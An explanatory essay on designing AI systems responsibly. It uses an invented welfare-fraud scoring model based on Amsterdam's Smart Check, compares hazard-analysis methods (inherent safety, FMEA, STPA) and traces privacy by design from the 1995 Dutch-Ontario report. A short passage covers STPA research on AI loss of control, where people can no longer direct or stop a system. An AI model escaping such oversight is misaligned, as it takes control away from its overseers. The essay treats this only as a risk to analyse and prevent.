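# Responsible AI by design: anticipating harm before a system is built

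## What "responsible by design" means

Responsible by design is the principle that the people who make an AI system should look for the harm it could do before they build it, and use what they find to shape the design. Design here includes the system's purpose, its data, its software, the people who act on its output, and the decision whether to build it at all. The principle is related to two older practices. In safety engineering, engineers look for dangers in a plan before anyone builds the machine. Privacy by design makes protecting personal data a system's default.

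*Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022), a collection of patterns for software architects, uses the phrase differently, to mean protective features that developers embed in the product. A search for harms may well lead a team to such features, but a team can also copy them from a catalogue without looking for harms first.

### Designing first or repairing later

The usual alternative is to build first and repair later. In computer security this is called "penetrate-and-patch", because attackers find a hole and the maker then sends out a fix. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for the Computing Community Consortium, objects that a system repaired this way stays open to the next attack. It asks instead how engineers can make systems "responsible by design", and takes privacy as an example. If a service collects information about its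 users only when they opt in, its central database holds less, so a thief who breaks in gets less, even by a method nobody had thought of. A patch closes one known hole but leaves the same amount of data in the database. The designers of the opt-in service had to foresee that data might leak, but not how.

A business unit that hoped to make money from the data will object to the opt-in default, and Bliss and colleagues want that argument to happen before release. They also repeat a well-known claim that an error costs 30 times more to correct after release than in the design phase, but their stronger point is that some harms can't be undone.

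Bliss and colleagues give MS-DOS, the operating system of early IBM personal computers, as an example of a design that became unsuitable when its use changed. It was designed for the requirements of the early 1980s, when one person used one standalone machine. Later, computers had several users each and, more importantly, were connected to networks such as the internet, which changed the risks. Any upfront analysis assumes some use, and its conclusions hold only as long as that assumption does. Bliss and colleagues think that many unforeseen harms were foreseeable, and they conclude that designers should be as forward-thinking as possible. That is fair, but it is not much of a method. It would be more practical to write the assumption down, so that someone notices when it fails.

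There is also a case for building first. Users find faults that the team would not have predicted, and a team that releases something small and corrects it quickly may learn more in a month than it could by speculating. This works when faults are visible, minor and reversible. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that met none of these conditions. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud, and over 90% of its fraud flags were false. The agency took more than two years to discover this, and by then the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

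Waiting can also leave a system's maker unable to fix the harm. Third-party cookies, the small markers that record what a person does on a website, began as a convenience for tasks like online shopping, but data harvesters turned them into tracking tools. John Hennessy, a computer scientist who sat on a National Academies committee on responsible computing, argues in Stanford HAI's *Computer Scientists Can't Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022) that researchers could have built in more protection before cookies became a universal standard.

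All of this argument rests on examples. Bliss and colleagues do not compare projects that searched for harms first with projects that did not, and a reader could find examples of products that their makers fixed without much trouble.

### An invented welfare system

Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications for welfare a year. Its investigators have time to look closely at 1,000 of them, which caseworkers now choose by judgement. Officials propose a model, trained on the records of past investigations, that would score every application for signs of fraud and send the 1,000 with the highest scores to the investigators. An investigator may then ask these applicants for bank statements, summon them to a meeting or visit their homes, but no one is refused benefits because of the score alone.

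The invented city closely resembles Amsterdam, which developed and tested a model of this kind called Smart Check. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register and Lighthouse Reports' journalistic investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describe how it worked. The model used 15 pieces of information to score each application and flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

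### The steps of an upfront analysis

An upfront analysis is any structured search for possible harms that a team makes before it builds or releases a system. Methods differ in vocabulary and paperwork, but most follow similar steps: the team states the system's purpose, lists the people affected, lists the possible harms, ranks them, chooses mitigations or drops the project, and records what to check later. Each step has a counterpart in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST does not require this order and is now revising the framework.

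"Detect fraud" would be too vague a purpose for the invented city, because an applicant who forgets a savings account and an applicant who hides one both submit incorrect forms, but only the second commits fraud. In its internal documents, Amsterdam set a more exact goal of investigating fewer applicants and rejecting a higher share of those it investigated. With a purpose that exact, the team can ask whether it needs AI to achieve it. NIST advises teams to look for alternatives without AI, and an obvious one for the city is an application form that catches missing documents before anyone has to look for them.

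The list of people should go beyond the investigators who will use the scores. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page card for this, which separates those who pay for a system, those who run it, those who use it and those it affects. In the city, the council pays for the system and the investigators use it. The applicants, their partners and their children have the most to lose but no part in the purchase. They are indirect stakeholders, meaning that the system affects them although they never use it.

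Most of the harms can be anticipated from their position. The model may flag honest people for investigation, and may do so more often in some groups than in others. Investigators may trust high scores too much. Investigations may delay payments, the collected data may leak, and people who need help may decide not to apply.

The team ranks these harms by how likely each one is and how bad it would be. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 selected applications contain errors, so that the other 400 households selected each year are investigated needlessly. Suppose also that 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants are immigrants, and that they account for 200 of the 400 mistakes. The model then wrongly selects 6.7% of immigrant applicants and 2.9% of everyone else, a gap that the overall figure hides. The city also can't excuse the 400 mistakes by pointing to better results on average. The National Academies'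 *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) points out that when a model guides policy for a whole population, improvements in one place can make up for errors in another, but a mistaken prediction about one person's life can't be offset in this way.

A mitigation is a change to a system or its use that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The city could select fewer applications, leave out information that stands in for nationality, or first send a letter asking for the missing document and visit homes only if the letter fails. Besides mitigating a serious risk, NIST lists transferring it to someone else, accepting it, or avoiding it as possible responses. For the city, avoiding the risk may mean dropping the project.

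If the project goes ahead, the team writes down what somebody must check after release, for example the share of wrongly selected applicants in each group, and the figure at which the city will switch the model off. The team also records the use it assumed, because in a few years another department may want the scores for housing benefit or for people who already receive welfare. The model would then be used in conditions it wasn't designed for, as MS-DOS was when it was connected to the internet.

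### Before choosing, before building, before release

Calls for "early" analysis often treat three different stages as one. NIST, for instance, describes a single go/no-go decision about whether to "design, develop, or deploy" a system, but a team has very different choices at each stage.

Before anyone has chosen a concept, the question is which system to build, if any. Jung and colleagues borrow the designer Bill Buxton's distinction between "making the right thing" and "making the thing right", and argue that most work on responsible AI has concerned the second. Kawakami and colleagues make the same complaint about toolkits, most of which assume that somebody has already decided to develop the system. Their guidebook, written with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups, contains 132 questions for an agency to discuss before it makes that decision.

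Jung and colleagues tested such a choice in 90-minute workshops. Fifteen professionals in four teams rated six ideas for AI in education, first alone and then together. All four teams placed the same two ideas, a system that grades teachers and a camera system that watches pupils for signs of cheating, among those with high risk and low benefit. The agreement is encouraging, but the company was fictional and the researchers had deliberately included some risky ideas, so the workshops provide little evidence about a firm whose chief executive is already committed to a risky idea.

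Before building starts, the team has a concept, but the design is still open. The invented city can still decide what data to use, how many people to select and who checks the model's advice. It can also ask whether the system is likely to work. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined 774 uses of AI, many from collections of harmful incidents. They trace many harms to a gap between the performance a task requires and what a model can realistically achieve. For example, a rough transcript is good enough for voicemail but not for a court. They argue that some concepts have this gap before anyone writes code, and that later attempts to remove bias from the model can even make it worse.

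Amsterdam's training data had two problems that a team could have found on paper at this point. Investigators had marked more than half of the past cases in it as worth investigating, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of the people it covered. The city also admitted that the marks depended on subjective interpretation.

Before release, the team has a finished system to test, so it has much better evidence than at earlier stages but fewer options: release, repair, delay or withhold. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Withholding a finished model is a serious and expensive decision, but a company can make it without having asked, before building the model, what harm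 it might do. The episode is therefore evidence about testing before release, not about the earlier stages.

### Three levels of effect

An upfront analysis may work in three senses. It may lead people to foresee more harms, change a design or a decision, or reduce harm after release. In the invented city, these would mean that the team notices the danger to immigrant applicants, that it alters or abandons the model because of that danger, and that fewer people go through a pointless investigation as a result.

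People who foresee a harm may lack the power to act on it. Most of the professionals in the workshops had no part in deciding what new products their employers built. The few who did told Jung and colleagues that board members or investors often overrode the final choice in favour of something more ambitious.

A changed design may also fail to reduce the harm, as happened in Amsterdam. The developers foresaw that the model might treat groups unequally and tested it on real applications before the results had any consequences for applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly selected people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city then changed the weights of past cases in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch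 ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and the city shelved it.

The developers foresaw the harm and changed the design, but the pilot gave no sign that applicants were better off. It could not have clearly shown whether they were, because the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' selection, leaving the city with nothing to compare the model's errors against. The city was watching for bias, though, and stopped when it found some, which probably spared later applicants. Stopping was also a changed decision, although it came more from checking during use than from foresight.

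Less harm after release is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because it requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the analysis. If the invented city drops its model, there will be no wrongly selected applicants to count, and no proof that there would have been any. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) covers 37 publications about 27 tools, including workshop guides, documentation templates and fairness-testing software. Most of the evaluations examined whether people could use the tool, which is easier to measure. Only four of the publications directly discussed whether the tool was effective, and two of those described only "initial effectiveness", in a classroom and in a series of pilot workshops.

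## Safety engineering: finding hazards on paper

Chemical engineers originally learned what was dangerous about a plant from accidents. Later they began to search the plans for dangers first, using step-by-step methods called hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions, so a tank of hot, flammable liquid is a hazard even if it never leaks. Some AI researchers now want developers to use the same methods.

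### Remove, guard, warn

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped and formed a cloud of vapour that exploded. Plants of this type held large amounts of hot liquid under pressure because, according to Trevor Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants*, the process was inefficient. Each pass through the reactor converted only a little of the raw material, so most of it had to be sent through repeatedly.

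Until then, companies controlled such hazards with better procedures, extra safety systems and emergency response, according to *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, published by the US National Society of Professional Engineers. Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, argued for removing the hazard instead. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) dates the idea to his 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

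Kletz describes how engineers can use less of a dangerous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less dangerous form, or eliminate the equipment or operation that creates the danger. For example, a waterworks can control the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Excess carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve, so nobody can overdose the water. In another plant, two men were needed to operate two valves on different floors. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding between the men.

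He also distinguishes inherent safety from protection that works without an operator. A water spray has to be turned on by somebody or something, and its valves may stick. Fire insulation doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Inherent safety means using a material that doesn't burn, so that neither protection is needed.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 standard for military systems, turns this preference into a fixed order. Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard by choosing another design or material. If that isn't feasible, they should change the design to make harm less likely or less severe. The next options are engineered features that interrupt an accident, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards that could kill or permanently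 disable someone, teams should avoid relying on this last group alone. They may not record any hazard as eliminated on the basis of training.

In the invented city, an application form that can't be submitted without a bank statement would eliminate investigations into forgotten statements. Selecting 500 applications instead of 1,000 would expose fewer households to a mistake. Software that keeps paying benefits during an investigation would be a guard. A note on the investigator's screen that 4 in 10 flagged applications are correct would be a warning. A training day about not trusting the scores too much would come last. Engineers presumably need this order in writing because the training day is the easiest measure to arrange.

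Even a cheaper and safer design may not get built. Kletz gives the example of Higee, a compact rotating machine for distillation that could halve the cost of the equipment. Very few of the machines were in use, even at the company that invented them. Operating managers doubted that rotating equipment was reliable, and project managers didn't want to risk delays for a saving that was small compared with the cost of a whole plant. Companies organised as separate businesses often had no central department to pay for a trial.

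Disasters seem to have persuaded companies faster. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, at Bhopal in India drew attention to stocks that were convenient to keep but not essential, and many companies then cut theirs drastically. Kletz calls his suggestions "aims, not panaceas", and admits that a safer design can bring hazards of its own, since Higee, for example, has more moving parts than the equipment it replaces.

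### Going through the parts: FMEA

The order of preference is useful only once somebody has found the hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides a system or process into parts or steps and lists how each could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The team then rates every failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity, how often it will occur and how difficult it is to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

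For the invented city, the parts might be the application form, the link to other records, the model, the list that goes to investigators and the program that sends letters. Suppose the link attaches a stranger's bank account to a family's application. The family appears to have hidden money, and after an investigation the city wrongly denies them benefits. The team scores this failure 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence, because it should be rare, and 5 for difficulty of detection. Suppose the letter program also sometimes sends the same request twice, which confuses people but does little damage. The team scores this 3, 6 and 5 on the same scales.

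Leaving a family without an income has a risk priority number of 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, and sending a duplicate letter has one of 3 × 6 × 5 = 90, so both failures have the same priority.

The ratings are only ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different numbers, and that 24 different combinations all give 120. They also note that small changes in a rating can have very unequal effects. If the city's team decides that it has underrated the severity of both failures by one point, the wrongly refused family rises to 100 and the duplicate letter to 120, so the trivial failure now ranks first.

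Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, ran into this problem with a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. They rated failures on scales from 1 to 5. One failure, an attacker impersonating a measuring device in the car, received the highest severity but a very low probability. Its risk priority number was 15, while the highest in the analysis was 80. They call the number misleading in such cases.

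The car industry has had an alternative since 2019. Teams still give the three ratings, but they look up the priority in a table in which severity counts most and detection least. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues compared this table with the older approach in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026). Nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres rated 63 ways radiotherapy could go wrong. The table selected 7 as high risk. The older approach selected 30, including all 7, by taking the top quarter of risk priority numbers and everything with a severity of at least 8.

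Rangel and colleagues prefer the table because it is clearer and takes less time. But it left out a machine colliding with a patient, a failure with a severity of 9 that the older approach had selected. The shorter list also depended on how they combined the nine physicists' ratings, using the lowest for occurrence, the highest for severity and the average for detection. When they used the worst rating on every scale, the table selected 38 failures and the older approach 30. They compared the lists with each other and not with later accidents, so it is hard to tell which was better.

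### When no part has failed: STPA

An FMEA team looks for parts that fail, but some accidents happen even though every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft had to switch off its engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected the ground. These sensors normally also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not include this. The software took the signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

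A less expensive example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with a security device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The devices worked as designed and disabled the cars when the ferries moved. The cars could not drive off at the port, and the ferries were stuck there until enough tow trucks arrived.

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents like these. She treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something gives commands, receives information about the result, and has to keep the system out of dangerous states. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the work into four steps, which the invented city could follow before it has a model.

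The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that a family can't pay its rent. The hazard is that the city withholds money from a family entitled to it. The team then restates the hazard as a constraint on the design: the city must not withhold such money.

Next the team draws the control structure. The council sets a target for the welfare department, the department decides how many applications to select, the model picks them, and the investigators deal with the applicants. Information such as investigation results and applicants' complaints should also travel back up. If the drawing has no line from the applicants to anyone who can change the model, the team has already found a flaw in the design.

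The team then takes each command, which engineers call a control action, and asks how it could cause harm. In the city, the most important command is opening an investigation.

| How the action can do harm | Opening an investigation in the invented city |
|---|---|
| Given | An investigator opens one on a correct application, and the payment has to wait. |
| Withheld | Nobody investigates an application in a stolen name, so its real owner later can't get benefits. |
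| Mistimed | The investigation begins before the applicant has had time to send a missing document. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The investigator closes the case without reading the applicant's reply, or leaves it open for weeks after the document arrives. |

In the last step, the team works out why each of these might happen. For example, an investigator may leave a case open because the software doesn't show that a document has arrived, a flaw that is easy to correct while the design is still on paper.

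A less obvious cause of wrongly opened investigations is a feedback loop. Suppose the city retrains its model every year on the latest investigations. Investigators have looked only at applications the model selected, so they have found errors only among those applicants. The new model gives similar people even higher scores, and the next year's results appear to confirm those scores. No part has failed, since the model ranks applications as intended, the investigators record what they find, and the department retrains on schedule. A good FMEA team might notice this loop too, but going through the parts one at a time would not lead them to it.

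Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no step for rating how severe hazards are or deciding which to deal with first. By using STPA, the city avoids FMEA's bad arithmetic, but it still needs a way to rank the results.

### Comparing methods and repeating analyses

Researchers mostly compare these methods by counting the hazards that people find with them, so the results show how well people anticipate hazards but not whether anything became safer. Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA uncovered every cause that the traditional methods did and many more, at much lower cost. Sulaman and colleagues object that the people who had compared STPA with methods such as FMEA were involved in developing STPA.

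Their own comparison was more even. One analyst applied STPA to the car's braking system, and another, who had the same documents but had not read the STPA results, applied FMEA. Both took about the same time. Together they found 30 hazards. Eight were found only with FMEA, including the attacker who impersonates a measuring device. The paper gives two counts for the other 22. Its diagram shows 13 found with both methods and 9 only with STPA, while its hazard-by-hazard list shows 11 of each. Software hazards, which STPA's supporters see as its strength, were about as common in the FMEA results. STPA produced more detailed causes, especially for missing and delayed signals.

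STPA did better in a controlled experiment. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. The groups applied each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning system. After two hours of training in a method, they had two hours to write down what the software must do to be safe. The table gives the average results.

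| Method | Share of all safety requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

The students wrote about a third more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took about a quarter more time. The extra time contradicts the claim of lower cost, although it was well spent if the extra requirements were good. The shares of requirements add up to 100%, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner seem to have added the lists together without removing duplicates. If so, the percentages show which method produced the longest lists but not what each one missed. The groups also merged their members' findings, which leaves three lists per method.

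Who does the analysis may matter as much as the method. In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two teams from two British hospitals carry out an FMEA of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described the process in the same five steps, and each found 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were found by both teams, so each team missed 33 that the other found.

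This overlap is smaller than the one between FMEA and STPA in the car study. Antibiotics and brakes are too different for a strict comparison, but the result makes it hard to credit either method with the hazards that only one analyst found, because a different person using the same method might also have found them.

Ratings also vary between scorers and between institutions. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* concerns lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Scorers there differed by more than 5 points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failures, and they settled the final scores in a meeting. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*, which covers another form of radiotherapy, staff at one institution ranked a corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time as the worst failure. Staff at the other ranked it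 15th, largely because they thought it much easier to detect.

Some of these differences are legitimate, because an institution that checks a calculation twice runs less risk from a faulty spreadsheet. A developer who copies another company's list of AI risks may also copy ratings that depend on safeguards the developer doesn't have.

Shebl and colleagues later checked the antibiotic teams' results against incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. STPA might have led them to do so, since it requires every team to ask what happens if an action is withheld, though this is speculation. The 22 reports are also a small and incomplete record, because staff don't report everything that goes wrong.

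These analyses take time that people may not have. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 analyses. They abandoned 7 of the others because participants had no time. The Canadian physicists met about once a month, and their work took roughly three years. An AI company that releases several models a year would need a faster method or have to reuse most of each analysis for the next model.

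### Applications to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes that the companies building the most capable models state in their safety frameworks which method of hazard analysis they use. It recommends that a company without one try STPA on one threat, with one or two people. Somebody who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. When the company adds a mitigation, the analysts should repeat the analysis to see whether it helps, and they can often reuse parts of the earlier work. The trial is meant to show what STPA costs and what it achieves, so the proposal is not evidence that the method works in an AI company.

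Other researchers have applied STPA to loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends STPA because it can help analysts find risky scenarios that aren't obvious and it covers the people and organisations around a model.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) goes further by turning hazards into constraints. One constraint is that a developer's safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. This rule is sensible but would be very hard to check. An engineer can read the pressure in a tank from a gauge and compare it with a limit, but a developer would need to measure what the model can really do and how much the safeguards can withstand, and then find a way to compare the two.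 Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the company is obeying its own constraint. It is still better to discover this problem while writing the constraint than after an accident.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) concerns an AI safety device in a physical plant, which predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread so that operators understand the danger. The AI may improve protection, but engineers can't fully predict its behaviour, so the design has to include ways to detect and handle unreliable output. For example, an operator who trusts a wrong prediction may not order a necessary evacuation. The paper recommends adding STPA to traditional methods rather than replacing them, which fits the evidence from the car study.

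### From plants to learned behaviour

The order of preference and the habit of analysing people and software together carry over to AI without much difficulty, but failure probabilities don't. A plant designer knows how pumps and valves fail and often has long records of how frequently they do. The Department of Defense doesn't use such figures even for ordinary software. Its standard says the probability that a software function will fail "cannot be based on historical data", because most programs are specific to one application.

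The Department's engineers consider how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. That control ranges from no influence on safety to acting alone, with nobody able to step in before an accident. The more control the software has and the more severe the possible harm, the more analysis and testing the team must do.

This would suit the invented city better than a rating for occurrence, which the team would have to make up. A model that suggests applications to a caseworker has less control than one that sends its top 1,000 applications straight to investigators.

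The checks are harder to apply to learned models. For software with the most control and the gravest possible harms, the Department requires an analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as thorough safety tests. In conventional software, a programmer writes each rule and a colleague can read it. The code of a learned model mostly describes how to train and run it. Whether the model gives an applicant 0.5 or 0.6 depends on numbers that training produced and nobody specified one by one. An FMEA team can write down "the model gives a wrong score", but it can't divide that failure into smaller ones as it could with a pump, or say in advance whom the wrong scores will affect. In Amsterdam's pilot, for example, the wrong scores affected different groups than in the earlier test.

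Removing a hazard is also less straightforward. A plant without cyclohexane can't leak it, but if a city deletes nationality from its training data, a model may still partly reconstruct it from an applicant's address, family size or work history. Kletz's rule holds literally for stored data, as in the opt-in service, but not for patterns that a model can find in the remaining data.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't draw a complete control structure, because it doesn't know every use that customers will find for the model. The invented city, by contrast, knows who will act on the scores and what they can do to an applicant, so it can carry out most of an STPA by assuming that the model may produce any score. Before anyone trains the model, the city can decide that payments will continue during an investigation, so that honest applicants keep their income even if the model selects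 them.

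## Privacy by design: from principle to legal duty

Kletz advised chemical companies to store less of anything that could leak. In 1995 the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, and the Registratiekamer, the Dutch data protection authority, gave designers of information systems similar advice about people's names. Their joint report described how a system can serve people without identifying them. Ann Cavoukian, who co-authored the report, later promoted the idea as privacy by design, and EU law has required a version of it since 2018.

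### Does the system need a name?

The report's technical volume was the Registratiekamer's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (1995). Working with a Dutch research laboratory, the authority divided the use of an information system into five processes: giving a user rights, recognising the user, checking what the user may do, recording the use and charging for it. Ordinary systems relied on the user's identity in all five, but the Registratiekamer concluded that only giving rights and charging ever require it, and only in some cases. A hotel guest, for example, can get into the swimming pool by showing a room key. A traveller over 65 can get a half-price ticket by showing an official statement of age that omits their name.

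The designer then adds an "identity protector", which separates the parts of the system that hold the user's name from the parts that don't. It may be a smart card, a program or a trusted third party. It gives the user a pseudonym and reveals the name only in agreed circumstances, such as fraud. The Registratiekamer's guideline for designers was to "minimize the identity domain", or keep the part that holds the name as small as possible. In one of its examples, a company's telephone exchange records each employee's outgoing calls under a code that changes daily. The company can still calculate waiting times and bill its departments.

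The Registratiekamer tied these decisions to the stages of a project. During analysis, the team asks how much personal data the system needs. During design, it decides where to put the identity protector. During implementation, it checks for anything that could bypass the protector, such as serial numbers that hardware generates automatically.

The report also contains an early argument about defaults. New digital telephone networks could show a caller's number to the person receiving the call, and callers who didn't want this had to enter a code first. The Registratiekamer preferred to hide the number unless the caller chose to show it. Callers have the same choice either way, but hiding the number by default also protects people who have never heard of the code.

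### Two ways to build a toll road

In the late 1980s the Dutch transport ministry considered charging drivers for the roads they used. The Registratiekamer compared two designs. In the first, equipment at each toll point reads the car's number plate, and the driver gets a bill later. In the second, the driver loads money onto a smart card, for example at a petrol station, and the card pays automatically as the car passes. The card sends an electronic document worth a fixed amount, which the toll company accepts because it carries the company's own digital signature.

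A driver who tops up the card with cash stays anonymous. If the money comes from a bank account, the bank could record which documents it signed for whom, but a "blind signature" prevents this. The Registratiekamer compares it to stamping an envelope that contains a banknote without a value and a sheet of carbon paper. The bank stamps the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the stamp onto the note. When someone spends the note, the bank recognises its stamp but can't tell whose envelope the note was in.

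If a million drivers each pass four toll points a day on 220 days a year, the toll company collects 880 million records a year of whose car was where under the first design, and the same number of payments without names under the second.

| What happens | Number plates in a central database | Prepaid card in the car |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the database | The thief learns where every driver went. | The thief gets a list of anonymous payments. |
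| An employee is curious about a neighbour | The employee can follow the neighbour's car from day to day. | The employee has nothing to look up. |
| Another authority wants the records for a new purpose | The company can hand them over. | The company has no such records. |
| A thief breaks into the car | The thief finds no card. | The thief can spend the money on the card. |
| Somebody watches the toll point from the roadside | The watcher sees the car. | The watcher sees the car. |

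The card rules out the first three harms because the company never had the travel histories. As with the opt-in service, the designers don't need to predict how the thief, the employee or the authority would try to get them. In safety engineering terms, they have removed a hazard, while a team that encrypts the central database has put a guard around it.

The card doesn't protect drivers from someone watching at the roadside, and it creates a new risk of losing money. It also makes some legitimate tasks harder. A driver who disputes a charge can't ask the company for a list of journeys, and the police can't use the records to find a stolen car.

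A small change could undo the protection. The Registratiekamer describes a variant in which each driver has one permanent pseudonym, and warns that privacy is in danger as soon as someone can link that pseudonym to the driver. Making the link might be easy, since few people share the same morning drive from one street to one office. Equipment in the car that broadcasts a fixed serial number would have the same effect. Checking only whether the system uses pseudonyms would not distinguish these versions from the safer design.

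The same choice exists for internet-connected household devices. A conference of data protection commissioners, in a statement summarised by LexBlog, recommended processing data on the device itself, or encrypting it end to end, to control the security risks.

The invented city has a similar option for checking savings. It could collect bank statements from all 10,000 applicants, or it could ask each applicant's bank for a digitally signed answer to just one question, whether the applicant's savings are below the legal limit. With the signed answers, nobody who broke into the city's computers could find out what applicants buy or which doctors they pay. The city would also have no statements to pass on to the housing department in a few years. A bank could still give a wrong answer, so applicants would need a way to challenge it.

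### Seven principles

Cavoukian launched the seven "foundational principles" of privacy by design in 2009, while she was Ontario's privacy commissioner, as she recalls in an article for Standards University. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners endorsed them in Jerusalem in its *Resolution on Privacy by Design* (2010). The principles tell organisations to prevent privacy problems rather than repair them, make privacy the default, build it into the design, keep the system's full functionality, protect data throughout its life, be open about what they do, and respect users.

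The commissioners invited one another to promote the principles and work them into legislation. Cavoukian warned the conference that, without action, privacy would be gone by 2020, according to a press release from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission made privacy by design one of its three recommended practices for protecting privacy online, as Cavoukian notes in *Privacy by Design*, and the principles are now available in more than 40 languages. Official approval and translations don't show whether the principles changed any products.

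Critics say the principles are too vague for software engineers, and the toll road shows why. A team that had chosen the number-plate design could encrypt its database, publish a clear privacy notice and delete the records after five years. It could then claim to have followed most of the seven principles while still collecting every driver's movements. The principle that privacy should be part of the design mostly restates the name "privacy by design". "Minimize the identity domain", written 14 years earlier, is more useful here because it gives a reason to choose the card.

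*The 7 Foundational Principles* offers further guidance on applying its principles. But Cavoukian presents this guidance as a framework from which others may develop detailed criteria, so much of the engineering remained to be done.

In her principle of full functionality, Cavoukian rejects the view that people must give up privacy for security, innovation or business interests. The prepaid card partly supports her, because the toll company still gets its money. But a company that planned to sell travel histories to advertisers would have none to sell, and the police would lose a source of evidence. Privacy and functionality can both be complete only once somebody has decided which functions count, and people often disagree about that decision.

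Other critics doubted that engineers could build the law into technology at all. EDRi's *Commission workshop on Privacy Enhancing Technology* describes an early dispute over this. John Borking, formerly of the Dutch authority, defended privacy-enhancing technology as the best way to stop organisations from linking their databases. Stephan Goldberg, a Swedish business representative, replied that this reflected "the typical idea of engineers that law is simple". He had a point, because a program can leave out a name but can't determine whether an organisation has a good reason to collect it.

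### From principles to engineering

Critics have called privacy by design vague, and privacy engineers have responded with more specific methods. Design strategies give a team a short list of options: collecting less data, replacing names with pseudonyms, keeping databases separate, processing data on the user's device, and deleting it on a schedule. In threat modelling, the team maps where data is stored and where it travels, and asks at each point who could learn something they shouldn't.

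The 1995 report already contained a simple model of this kind. The Registratiekamer drew a system as four elements: the user, the service provider, the database and the service. It treated every connection between them as a possible threat, because identifying data could spread along it.

In a drawing of the invented city's data flows, one line runs from the application form to the company that maintains the model, and another runs from the database to the investigators' screens. The company has to know whether the model works, but it doesn't need applicants' names. The investigators need names, but only for the 1,000 applications they will investigate. If the city designs the screens accordingly, investigators won't see the other 9,000 households. The drawing resembles the control structure in STPA, but it shows the flow of data rather than commands and feedback, so a team could well use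 both.

Such methods make it easier to find and compare designs, but they leave open how much protection is enough. The team still has to decide whether the investigators should see one year of an applicant's finances or five.

### What Article 25 requires

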